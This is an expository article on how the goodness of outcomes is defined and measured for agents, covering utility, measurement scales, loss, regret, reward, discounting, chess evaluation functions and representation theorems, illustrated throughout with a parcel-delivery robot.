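# Preference, utility and performance measures: how the goodness of outcomes is defined and measured for computational agents

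## What does it mean to measure how good an outcome is?

In economics, philosophy and computer science, utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is by the standard of a person or other agent. Economists use it to explain what people buy, decision theorists use it to work out which choices are reasonable when the future is uncertain, and engineers use it to specify what a machine should aim for. Because no instrument measures utility directly, someone has to derive the numbers from comparisons between outcomes (this one is better than that one). What the numbers mean depends on both the comparisons and the procedure used to convert them.

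### Outcomes, preferences and utility

An agent is anything that chooses between courses of action, such as a person, a company or a computer program. An outcome is what a choice leads to, described in enough detail to include everything that matters to the comparison. For a robot that carries parcels across a town, three outcomes are enough for most purposes: the parcel arrives on time, it arrives late, or the robot loses it. If the customer minds a two-day delay far more than a ten-minute one, "late" is too coarse and has to be split into two outcomes.

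A robot given only a goal, such as "deliver on time", has no way to rank the outcomes that fall short of it. *2534 Lecture 2*, a set of notes from a University of Toronto computer science course, illustrates this with a choice of drinks. A goal of coffee gives no guidance when coffee is unavailable or half an hour away, but someone who prefers coffee to orange juice and orange juice to tea knows what to choose instead. Similarly, once the robot is behind schedule, the goal gives it no reason to prefer delivering the parcel late to dropping it in the canal.

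A ranking of outcomes in pairs is a preference relation. Disciplines differ over what a preference is, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) no treatment yet serves all of them, but they largely share the notation. Logicians usually start from weak preference, written A ≽ B and read "A is at least as good as B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the other two relations from it:

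- Strict preference, A ≻ B: A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. On time is better than late.
- Indifference, A ∼ B: A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold. A customer who is out all day may be indifferent between a parcel at noon and a parcel at one.

A utility function *u* assigns a number to each outcome so that better outcomes get higher numbers and equally good outcomes get the same number. For the robot, let *u* be 10 for on time, 6 for late and 0 for lost. No utility function can represent preferences that run in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

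The robot seldom chooses an outcome directly. It chooses a route, which is a lottery, meaning a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose the canal path gets the parcel there on time (utility 10) half the time and loses it (utility 0) the other half, while the main road always gets it there late (utility 6). The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The canal path scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and the main road scores 6, so the main road has the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls choosing by this average the orthodox normative theory of choice under uncertainty. This deliberately thin account of rationality concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together and leaves aside whether the agent ought to care about parcels.

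### What different scales allow one to say

The route calculation depends on more than the order of the numbers 10, 6 and 0. Squaring them gives 100, 36 and 0, which keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the squared numbers are an equally good utility function by the definition above. But the canal path now averages 50 and the main road 36, so the robot should take the canal path instead.

Psychologists had the same problem measuring sensation. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether sensations, such as how loud a sound seems to a listener, could be measured. When it reported in 1940, its 19 members were as divided as when they began. One member argued that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it meant to add two sensations. The Harvard psychologist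 Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that the committee had been arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined it broadly as the "assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", and then asked which changes to the numerals would leave a scale as useful as before. Numerals that can be changed in more of these ways carry less information about what is being measured.

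| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Familiar case | What one can say about deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | On time is better than late |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add any constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Going from lost to late is 1.5 times the improvement of going from late to on time |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length | On time is 5/3 as good as late |

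Temperature illustrates the middle row. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so calling the second "twice as hot" reflects only where Celsius puts zero. Ratios of differences, however, are the same in both scales. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees. For length, ratios of the measurements themselves are also the same in different units. A plank twice as long as another in metres is twice as long in feet, because zero length is zero in both.

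Stevens also included a nominal scale, where numerals are only labels, like those on football shirts. He noted that the type of scale depends on the operations used to measure something. Temperature measured by equal expansions of a fluid is on an interval scale, while absolute temperature, he thought, is probably on a ratio scale. Whether utility is ordinal or cardinal therefore depends on how it was obtained. Utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers has meaning. It is cardinal, in the modern sense, if it is on an interval scale, where ratios of differences have meaning and the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

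Averages require at least an interval scale, which is why squaring the utilities changed the robot's choice of route. Doubling every utility and adding 3 would not have changed it (the canal path would score 13 and the main road 15). A median requires only that the results be ranked. If five parcels end up on time, on time, late, late and lost, the median result is "late" whatever numbers we assign, as long as they preserve the order. Stevens acknowledged that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores and often learned something from doing so, and he saw no point in banning the practice. He warned that the error grows as the steps between scores become more unequal, which also applies to a delivery firm's average star rating.

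### A short history of utility

Jeremy Bentham, in his *Principles of Morals and Legislation* of 1789, defined the goodness of an act by how much pleasure it produced and how much pain it prevented, and tried to explain how to measure that goodness. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras based a theory of prices on utility, particularly the utility of one more unit of a good. Jevons still treated utility as a quantity of pleasure.

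Textbooks often call Jevons, Menger and Walras cardinalists. Moscati (2011), in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, argues that they were not. Like nearly everyone else at the time, they understood measuring a thing as finding its ratio to a unit, as when we measure a plank in metres. In Stevens's terms, they wanted a ratio scale. They never found a unit of pleasure, but they kept utility in their theories anyway. Lenfant, in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, doubts that the early writers were so far from the modern notion and thinks that Moscati neglects what they said about the zero point. Moscati's reply, *More Light on Measuring Utility*, reports a word search which found that Jevons mentioned a zero of utility twice in his main book and Walras once. Word counts are crude evidence, but they do suggest that these economists were more concerned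 with the unit than with the zero point.

In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto showed that the theory of demand and market equilibrium needs only the order of a consumer's preferences. John Hicks helped make that view standard in the 1930s, and utility came to mean only an index of how options rank. During the same decade, a few economists asked what would follow if people could also rank *differences* in utility. Paul Samuelson named the result "cardinal utility" in 1938, though he and Hicks doubted that anyone could obtain it.

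In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived interval-scale utility by proving that an agent has such a utility function if its choices between lotteries meet certain conditions. For example, the customer could choose between a parcel that is certain to be late and a gamble in which the parcel either arrives on time or is lost. The odds of the gamble are varied until the customer has no preference between the two. If that happens when the chance of arriving on time is 0.6, then late is six tenths of the way from lost to on time, so it scores 6 when lost scores 0 and on time scores 10.

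Economists argued for a decade about what a utility number represents. Some thought it measured strength of feeling. Others, including Milton Friedman, came to treat it only as a device for predicting choices under risk. In 1954 Daniel Ellsberg wrote that a thing is "what is measured by a particular operation", a line Lenfant quotes from Moscati's book.

### Defining a quantity by how one measures it

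Ellsberg's phrase comes close to a doctrine from physics. The physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones to measure them. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Length, for example, is what one gets by laying a rod end to end along an object and counting how many times it fits. This is an operational definition, which defines a quantity by the procedure that measures it.

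Bridgman held that a concept is the procedure used to measure it, and he accepted that different procedures therefore measure different quantities. For example, a surveyor finds the width of a large field by sighting along beams of light and measuring angles. Strictly, in Bridgman's view, the surveyor has measured a different quantity from someone who lays down rods, and ought to give it another name. The usual objection is that this is absurd, because there is one length and there are several ways of finding it. The philosopher Carl Hempel, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), complained that the doctrine would multiply lengths and temperatures without end and defeat the scientific aim of a simple, unified account. Donald Gillies added that if the procedure is the concept, nobody can ask whether the procedure is valid, because it is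 valid by definition.

Bridgman allowed one name for what two procedures measure if they give the same numbers over the range where both work, but he wanted people to check this before assuming a single underlying quantity. The check is sensible for utility, even if it can seem pedantic for length, where rods and light beams agree. As Moscati observes, different methods of eliciting utilities that should in principle agree give different numbers, so the case for one underlying quantity still has to be made.

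Psychologists arrived at a milder use of the idea. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding without denying that hunger is also a feeling. An operational definition of this kind picks out a workable indicator and leaves the rest of the concept open to argument. (Stevens was a much fiercer operationist, to the point that Bridgman wrote privately in 1936 that he had washed his hands of him.)

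Economists adopted the word "operational" and loosened its meaning further. In his doctoral thesis of 1940 and then in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), Samuelson set out to derive "operationally meaningful theorems". *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis* (Backhouse, 2015) explains that he meant statements about the world that evidence could in principle refute. Backhouse finds this language closer to that of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who tied meaning to observation, than to Bridgman's. *Samuelson and the Non-Substitution Theorem* (Akhabbar, 2013) also separates Samuelson's test from Bridgman's. A theory can pass Samuelson's test even if some of its terms have no measuring procedure of their own, as long as evidence could in principle refute the theory.

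If the robot's customer chooses only between outcomes that are certain, the utilities 10, 6, 0 and the utilities 100, 36, 0 predict the same choices. No evidence could then favour one set over the other, so by Samuelson's standard the difference between them is meaningless. If the customer is offered lotteries and chooses by expected utility, the two sets can predict different choices. Samuelson himself worked from what shoppers buy at given prices rather than from lotteries, an approach now known as revealed preference.

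### Three questions to keep apart

How good an outcome is depends on whose preferences count. A delivery robot's customer wants the parcel by noon, the company may hardly mind a late delivery if it owes no refund, and pedestrians would like the robot to keep out of their way. The robot's own ranking of outcomes comes from its designer or its training, and it may match none of theirs. A utility function describes one ranking, and we can't tell from its numbers whether that was the right ranking to use.

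So far the number has measured a final outcome or, through the average, a lottery over outcomes. It could instead measure a history, which is the whole sequence of what the robot observed and did, or a single step, as a learning agent's reward does. Suppose the robot finishes two runs on time but knocks over a cyclist in one of them. A function defined only on "on time", "late" and "lost" gives both runs a 10. A designer can fix this by including the cyclist in the description of the outcome or by scoring histories from the start, but must first recognize that the cyclist matters.

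The number assigned to an outcome also depends on the procedure used to set it. A designer can simply stipulate it. An analyst can ask customers to rank outcomes, which yields only an order; offer them gambles, which can yield an interval scale if their answers are consistent enough; or study what they pay for. Two procedures can disagree without either having failed. Suppose star ratings put a late parcel close to one that came on time, while the sums people pay for faster delivery put it close to a lost one. The ratings may come from the person who received the parcel and the payment from the person who sent it. The ratings may also cover the whole visit, including the delivery robot's courtesy, while the payment was only for the arrival time.

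## What do economists and computer scientists call this measure?

Almost every field that uses a number like the delivery robot's has a different name for it. *What Is AI?*, a section of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, lists several. In control theory a controller minimizes a cost, in statistics a decision rule minimizes a loss, in operations research a policy (a rule for choosing actions) maximizes a sum of rewards, and in economics a decision maker maximizes utility or some measure of social welfare. People who work on optimization call any quantity they want to maximize or minimize an objective function.

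Often the terms differ only in sign. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a glossary in which a reward is the opposite of a cost, and maximizing a value function is the same as minimizing a cost function. In other cases the terms name different concepts, because the number measures something different or reflects a different person's standard. In the table, a rescaling is harmless if it doesn't change the agent's behaviour, and "linear" means the changes that an interval scale allows (multiplying by a positive constant, adding any constant).

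| Name | What it scores | Whose standard | Aim | Harmless rescalings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | An outcome | The person or agent who chooses | Maximize | Linear; any order-preserving change if there is no uncertainty |
| Payoff | A combination of all players' choices | Each player's own | Maximize | Linear, separately for each player |
| Welfare (as a sum) | An outcome for a group | Whoever decides how to weigh people | Maximize | One multiplier for everyone, any constants |
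| Loss | An action or a prediction, given the truth | The analyst | Minimize | Linear |
| Regret | An action, against the best one available | The analyst | Minimize | Linear |
| Cost (control) | A step | The engineer | Minimize | Multiplying; adding only if all runs are equally long |
| Reward | A step | The designer | Maximize | Multiplying; adding only if all runs are equally long |
| Return | A history | The designer, through the rewards | Maximize | Linear |
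| Value function (learning) | A state, or an action in a state | The designer, through the rewards | Maximize | Adding; multiplying only along with the rewards |
| Fitness | A candidate solution | The programmer | Maximize | Depends on how the program selects |
| Evaluation function | A position in a game | The programmer | Maximize for one side, minimize for the other | Any order-preserving change, in a pure minimax search |
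| Performance measure | A history of the surroundings | The designer | Maximize | Linear |
| Objective function | Any candidate answer | Whoever sets the problem | Either | Any order-preserving change to the final score |

### Utility, payoff, value and welfare

Economists use "utility" for one person's ranking of outcomes, though some psychologists still use it as Bentham did, for how pleasant an experience feels. "Payoff" comes from game theory, where the outcome depends on what several players do. If two robots meet on a narrow bridge, each one's payoff depends on whether both advance, both wait or one gives way. Some payoffs are utilities and others are sums of money, and the two can value the same options differently. In *Preferences and Utility*, a section of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth observe that most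 people would rather have a million dollars than toss a coin for two million or nothing. Both options average a million dollars, so the average utility must differ for these people.

"Value" has the least consistent meaning of these words. An economist may use it to mean the most that someone would pay. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, follow a convention from decision theory in which a value function ranks outcomes that are certain and a utility function also ranks lotteries. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, the value of a state is the total reward the program can expect from there on. But the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), written for engineers who control industrial processes, defines the optimal value function as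 the lowest expected future cost, so lower values are better.

Welfare is a different concept because it applies to a group. Multiplying the customer's utilities by 100 doesn't change what the customer chooses, but in a sum of the customer's, the company's and the pedestrians' utilities, it would make the customer's preferences outweigh everyone else's. Someone therefore has to decide how one person's units compare with another's, which isn't necessary when describing a single ranking.

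### Loss and regret

Statisticians usually count what goes wrong. A loss function, according to *Loss function*, assigns to an event a number that represents its cost. For the robot, let the loss be the shortfall from the best outcome: 0 for on time, 4 for late and 10 for lost. The canal path then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the main road a loss of 4, so the robot takes the main road, as it did when it maximized expected utility. The agreement is guaranteed, because each loss is 10 minus the utility. (Statisticians call expected loss "risk", which can confuse economists, for whom risk usually means uncertainty with known probabilities.)

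In machine learning, a loss more often scores a prediction than an outcome. Suppose the robot forecasts a trip of 20 minutes and the trip takes 30. The squared error, a common choice of loss, is 100. It would also be 100 if the trip took 10 minutes, although the customer would much prefer the shorter trip. If the robot correctly predicts that it will drop the parcel in the canal, its prediction loss is zero even though the delivery fails.

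Regret compares what an action achieved with what the best available action would have achieved in the same circumstances. To calculate it, we need to know why the canal path is risky, so suppose it is flooded half the time. On a clear day the canal path yields 10 and the main road 6, so taking the main road has a regret of 4. On a flooded day the canal path yields 0 and the main road 6, so taking the canal path has a regret of 6. Expected regret is therefore 0.5 × 6 = 3 for the canal path and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the main road. This difference of 1 equals the difference in expected utility, because the best achievable utility (8 on average) doesn't depend on which route the robot picks.

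Some analysts minimize the largest possible regret instead of the average, which can lead to a different choice from maximizing expected utility. If the canal path is clear 70% of the time, its expected utility is 7 and its expected regret 1.8, against 6 and 2.8 for the main road. The canal is now better on both averages. But the largest possible regret is still 6 on the canal and 4 on the main road, so these analysts would choose the main road. Regret also depends on the alternatives. If the canal path did not exist, taking the main road would involve no regret, even though the parcel would be just as late.

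### Cost, reward and return

Control engineers and designers of learning agents both score each step and add up the scores. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) defines a reward as a negative cost, so the plan with the lowest total cost has the highest total reward. Unlike designers of learning agents, control engineers usually assign zero cost to the target, such as a room at the set temperature, and a positive cost to everything else, so they can tell from the cost alone whether the system is on target.

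In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) prove that swapping costs for rewards makes no difference for any total that is linear in the step-by-step scores, such as a plain sum, a discounted sum or a long-run average. They object to how people choose the numbers. Engineers' costs tend to be physical quantities such as time or energy, while designers often invent rewards and adjust them until the agent behaves as intended. Georgiev and colleagues recommend what they call "truecost", a cost in the physical units of the system, or in money for a business.

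The total reward that a learning agent tries to maximize is called its return. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the discounted version, in which the next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 later rewards count for more.

Suppose the canal trip takes four steps and the main road takes eight. The designer gives a reward of 10, 6 or 0 on the last step and nothing before it. Without discounting, the expected returns equal the expected utilities. With γ = 0.9, the canal's expected return is 5 × 0.9³ ≈ 3.6 and the main road's is 6 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 2.9.

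| Measure | Canal path | Main road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 5 | 6 | Main road |
| Expected loss | 5 | 4 | Main road |
| Expected regret | 3 | 2 | Main road |
| Expected return, no discount | 5 | 6 | Main road |
| Expected return, γ = 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 | Canal path |
| Expected return, no discount, 1 off every step | 1 | −2 | Canal path |

The robot switches routes whenever γ is below about 0.955. A common reason to use a discount is to keep endless sums finite, but a designer who adds one only for that reason may not realize that it also makes the robot more willing to risk parcels. Taking 1 off the utility of every outcome does not affect the robot's choice, but taking 1 off the reward for every step, as in the last row, penalizes the longer route by four more points. Adding a constant to rewards is safe only if every run has the same number of steps, or if all runs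 go on forever with the same discount.

Georgiev and colleagues give an example in which discounting causes a worse problem. A robot stands at position 0 in a row of six positions and has to reach position 5. A step from position *x* costs *x* + 1, so walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also push against the wall at position 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per push, for an infinite total. But with a discount factor of 0.9, pushing forever costs 10 and walking to the goal costs about 11.4, so the optimal robot never reaches the goal. With a factor of 0.95, the costs are 20 and about 13.1, so the optimal robot walks to the goal.

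Potential shaping is a harmless way of altering rewards, even when runs differ in length. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the changes that preserve optimal behaviour. The designer assigns a number, the potential, to every place on the map, and each step then earns a bonus of γ times the potential of the next place minus the potential of the current one. If the potential is 0 wherever a trip ends, the bonuses along any route cancel except for the potential of the starting point. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states the general result that the expected return of every policy falls by the average potential of the starting state, so the ranking of policies does not change.

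### Goals as two-valued utilities

A goal that the robot either meets or misses is also a utility function, with one high number *H* for success and one low number *L* for failure. The expected utility of a plan is *L* + (*H* − *L*) × the probability of success, so the plan with the best chance of success has the highest expected utility. Haddawy and Hanks proved in 1990 that these step functions are the only utilities for which a higher chance of success always means a higher expected utility. For example, if the goal is "delivered", a plan that is certain to deliver late has a 100% chance of success and an expected utility of 6 on the customer's scale. A plan that has a 90% chance of delivering on time and otherwise loses the parcel is less likely to succeed, but has a higher expected utility of 9.

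With only two values, the robot's choice depends heavily on which outcomes the designer counts as success. If the goal is "delivered on time", the canal path succeeds half the time and the main road never does, so the robot takes the canal path. If the goal is "delivered", the main road always succeeds, so the robot takes the main road.

Partial satisfaction adds values between complete success and failure, such as the customer's 6 for a late parcel. In one of Haddawy and Hanks's examples, delivering three tons of rocks to a depot is better than delivering two, but delivering less than two is useless. Haddawy and Hanks also want to trade goals off against each other (if the library has lent out one of three books, bring the other two) and to count the fuel a plan burns. They want to cover goals that concern more than the final state, too, such as keeping something true from noon until midnight.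 Poole and Mackworth's *Agent Design Space* similarly distinguishes achievement goals, which need only be true at the end, from maintenance goals. For example, a robot might have to get a coffee and a banana to Sam by the end, without making a mess or hurting anyone at any point on the way.

Despite these limits, plain goals were the norm in automated planning. Haddawy and Hanks surveyed three conferences from the 1990s and found that 55 of 67 papers with planning algorithms used them. Goals were practical because a planner can work backwards from a stated goal to the actions that would achieve it. A planner that can only compare finished outcomes has to build whole plans, compare them and try again. Haddawy and Hanks therefore kept the goals and added graded scores to them, so that a planner could still judge an unfinished plan.

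### The designer's measure and the agent's utility

So far, the robot and the people who judge it have used the same set of numbers. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig distinguish the designer's performance measure from the agent's utility function. The performance measure scores the sequence of states that the agent's surroundings go through. It must not score the agent's own opinion of its success, or the agent could get a perfect score by deluding itself. The agent uses its utility function to choose actions. Russell and Norvig call this function "essentially an internalization of the performance measure". If the two agree, an agent that maximizes its utility is also rational by the designer's standard.

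An agent can be rational in this sense without having a utility function. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares that follows a single rule: if the square it is on is dirty, clean it, and otherwise move to the other square. Suppose the designer awards a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, clean squares stay clean, and the machine knows the layout but not where the dirt is. No other program then has a higher expected score. If the designer also deducts a point for every move, the same machine does badly because it keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean.

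Poole and Mackworth instead start from the agent's preferences and derive its utilities from its choices between lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. They call an agent rational if its preferences satisfy six consistency conditions. A robot that scores a lost parcel 10, a late one 6 and a punctual one 0, and chooses accordingly, can meet all six conditions and still perform very badly by the delivery company's performance measure. Russell and Norvig's distinction is therefore more useful to an engineer deciding whether to deploy the robot. Poole and Mackworth's definition is better suited to working out what a customer wants, since no outside standard applies to a customer's taste in delivery times.

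Learning agents need a link between the outer measure and the inner utility. Russell and Norvig describe an automated taxi that gets no tips from passengers it has shaken about. A reward marks part of what the agent observes as good or bad, and without one the missing tips would be just another observation. What the company wants, what the reward signals and what the taxi has learned to pursue may not match. The fourth edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds that the designer may not know the performance measure, either because it is hard to write down or because the eventual user is unknown.

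### Fitness and evaluation functions

In evolutionary computing, a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, such as delivery routes, and makes altered copies of the better ones. It chooses which ones to copy by a score called fitness. In biology, fitness measures how well an organism reproduces, whereas here the programmer defines the score first and reproduction depends on it. If the program copies the top half of the population, only the order of the scores matters. If it makes copies in proportion to fitness, routes scoring 10 and 5 get copies in the ratio 2 to 1, and adding 10 to both scores cuts the ratio to 4 to 3. Selection in proportion to fitness therefore treats the scores as a ratio scale, even if the programmer had no reason to think they were one.

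An evaluation function scores a position in the middle of a game. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) began with an exact function that equals +1 if White can force a win, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black can force a win. Calculating it would mean following some 10¹²⁰ possible games, so he proposed an approximation that adds up points for each side and subtracts Black's total from White's.

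In Shannon's approximation, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5, a queen 9 and the king 200. Each side loses half a point for every doubled, backward or isolated pawn (three kinds of bad placement) and gains a tenth of a point for every legal move it has. The king's value is arbitrary, as long as it is larger than the rest of the formula could add up to. The approximation has many possible values, while the exact function has only three. Shannon thought this was right for fallible players, who win easily when a queen ahead but with difficulty when a pawn ahead.

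Shannon's program looks a few moves ahead and assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. In his example, White has three moves, which score +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so White plays the first. This procedure, minimax, takes only the largest or smallest of a set of numbers and never averages them, so cubing the scores to get 1, −343 and −216 would not change White's move. A program can therefore play chess with a merely ordinal score, and for decades "one pawn ahead" needed no exact meaning.

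Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, scores positions in pawns. After its developers moved to evaluation by neural network, the score drifted away from the value of a pawn. The advantage the program needed for a 50% chance of winning rose from 113 hundredths of a pawn (centipawns) in June 2020 to 167 in July 2022, according to a developers' note that the website Next Chess Move reproduces in *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022). In November 2022 the developers fixed the figure at 100. Stockfish's FAQ now defines an advantage of 1.0 pawn as a 50% probability of winning, and 0.0 as equal chances for both sides with a draw nearly certain.

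This is an operational definition in Bridgman's sense, because it defines the measure by a procedure in which Stockfish plays itself at a set speed and the wins are counted. The pawn scale is uneven. On the curve that the developers fitted in September 2026, a side with an advantage of half a pawn wins about 7.5% of games, one pawn 50%, and one and a half pawns about 92.5%. The definition doesn't cover the whole scale. When the program finds a forced route into an endgame that its database lists as won, it instead displays a number just under 200 that indicates how many moves are needed to get there, so 199.50 means 25 moves.

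Because chess games can end in a draw, the probability of winning doesn't fully measure how good a position is. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that another program, Leela Chess Zero, used to predict an expected score, counting a draw as half a win. A position with a 40% chance of a win and a 60% chance of a draw scores 0.7 by this measure, the same as one with a 70% chance of a win and a 30% chance of a loss. A player who needs only a draw to win the tournament would much prefer the first position. Since July 2019, Leela's networks have predicted the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately.

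The numbers also depend on who is playing. In *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a user of the chess site Lichess compares its formula with Stockfish's. For an advantage of 100 centipawns, the Lichess formula gives a "win percentage" of 59, while Stockfish's gives 50% wins and almost 50% draws, an expected score of about 75%. This large gap is not surprising if the Lichess formula is meant for people, who lose leads more often than Stockfish does.

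Stockfish's developers have to keep refitting its centipawn scale because the program keeps changing. Their September note in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reports a new fit to about two million games, after which a position that used to show 78 centipawns shows roughly 100. The change affects only the displayed numbers, not the moves Stockfish plays.

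## When can preferences be turned into numbers?

A representation theorem proves that preferences meeting stated conditions can be described by a numerical function of a stated form. If every outcome is certain, mild conditions are enough for an ordinal utility. An interval scale requires preferences between lotteries, and these must meet stronger conditions, some of which people often violate.

### Outcomes that are certain

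Two conditions on preferences do most of the work:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

If there are finitely many outcomes, we can set each outcome's utility to the number of outcomes it is strictly better than. For the delivery robot, this gives 0 for lost, 1 for late and 2 for on time.

A similar method works for any countable set, meaning one whose members we can put in a list, even an endless one. We give the *n*th outcome on the list a weight of 1/2ⁿ and define the utility of A as the total weight of all outcomes strictly worse than A. The weights add up to at most 1, so every utility is finite. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity everything worse than B is also worse than A, so A's utility is at least as large as B's. If A is strictly better than B, A's utility also includes the weight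 of B, so it is strictly larger.

The method can fail when outcomes vary continuously. Suppose a customer cares about when a parcel arrives, which can be any exact moment, and whether it arrives upright. The customer always prefers the earlier parcel, however small the difference, and considers whether it is upright only when the arrival times are identical. This preference is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order. It is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it.

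To see why, suppose that numbers could represent these preferences. For each moment, the upright parcel would have a higher number than the upside-down one, with a gap between them. Gaps for different moments could not overlap, because both parcels at the earlier moment must score higher than both at the later one. Every gap contains a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so each moment would have its own fraction. But the fractions are countable and the moments in an hour are not, so there are not enough fractions for every moment to have one.

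In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu gave a condition that excludes such cases. Preferences are continuous if, whenever all the outcomes in a convergent sequence are at least as good as A, their limit is also at least as good as A, and the same holds for "at most as good as A". Preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous always have a continuous utility function if each outcome is a finite list of real numbers. The customer's preferences are not continuous. Upside-down parcels that arrive a minute before noon, half a minute before, a third of a minute before and so on are all better than an upright parcel at noon, but their limit, an upside-down parcel at noon, is worse.

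Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a utility function to exist. If the robot records times only to the nearest second, the outcomes are countable, so the customer's preferences have a utility function. One example is minus the arrival time in seconds, plus a half if the parcel is upright.

### Building a utility from lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies completeness and transitivity to lotteries and adds two conditions. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state them for lotteries over an agent's histories, before adding a further condition for rewards:

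- Independence: for any lotteries A, B and C and any probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if a *p* chance of A and otherwise C is at least as good as a *p* chance of B and otherwise C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability *p* that makes B exactly as good as a *p* chance of A and otherwise C.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. Both yield chocolate on tails, but on heads one yields an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer the coin that can yield the apple. Each flip yields either chocolate or fruit, never both, so the chocolate seems to give no reason to change one's mind about the fruit, even though chocolate might go better with banana than with apple in a meal.

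Poole and Mackworth derive the same theorem from six conditions because they list two more, monotonicity and decomposability, separately. Monotonicity means that a larger chance of the better of two outcomes is preferable. This follows from independence. For example, if a parcel has a 0.8 chance of arriving on time in one lottery and a 0.7 chance in another, and is otherwise lost, the lotteries differ only in a 0.1 chance that leads to on-time arrival in the first and loss in the second. Decomposability, which Poole and Mackworth nickname "no fun in gambling", means that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries is as good as a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. Bowling and colleagues' statement of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem treats these two as the same lottery from the start.

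The utility function can then be built in four steps.

1. Give the best outcome, on time, a utility of 1 and the worst, lost, a utility of 0.
2. For an outcome in between, such as late, find the probability *p* at which the customer is indifferent between that outcome and a *p* chance of on time, otherwise lost. Continuity guarantees that *p* exists, and monotonicity that there is only one. Let *p* be the outcome's utility.
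3. In any lottery, replace each outcome with its equivalent gamble between on time and lost. By independence, the new lottery is as good as the old one.
4. Multiply out the probabilities. Every lottery is now a gamble between on time and lost, and the chance of on time equals the lottery's expected utility. By monotonicity, the lottery with the higher expected utility is better.

The customer in earlier examples was indifferent when *p* was 0.6. Suppose a more cautious customer is indifferent between a parcel that is certain to be late and one with a 0.7 chance of arriving on time and a 0.3 chance of being lost. A late parcel then has a utility of 0.7 for this customer. If a route has a 0.5 chance of on-time delivery, a 0.4 chance of late delivery and a 0.1 chance of loss, its expected utility is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78. This customer therefore finds the route exactly as good as one with a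 0.78 chance of on-time delivery and a 0.22 chance of loss.

Suppose the robot can take a shortcut, which gives it a 0.8 chance of arriving on time, or the main road, which always makes it late. The shortcut has an expected utility of 0.8 and the main road 0.7, so the robot should take the shortcut. Raising the utility of arriving late from 0.7 to 0.9 keeps the outcomes in the same order but, like squaring the utilities in the earlier example, reverses the robot's choice, because the main road now has the higher expected utility.

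The same method works for outcomes outside the original range. Suppose the customer is indifferent between a lost parcel and a gamble with a 0.999 chance of on-time delivery and a 0.001 chance that the robot injures a pedestrian. The gamble's expected utility must then equal 0, the utility of a lost parcel, so 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × *u* = 0 and the injury has a utility of −999.

Some people will object to continuity, which guarantees that such a number exists. A customer who would rather lose the parcel than accept any chance of an injury, however small, has no point of indifference. One reply is that this customer still orders parcels, even though every delivery vehicle has some chance of hitting someone. This shows that few people live by the absolute rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is irrational.

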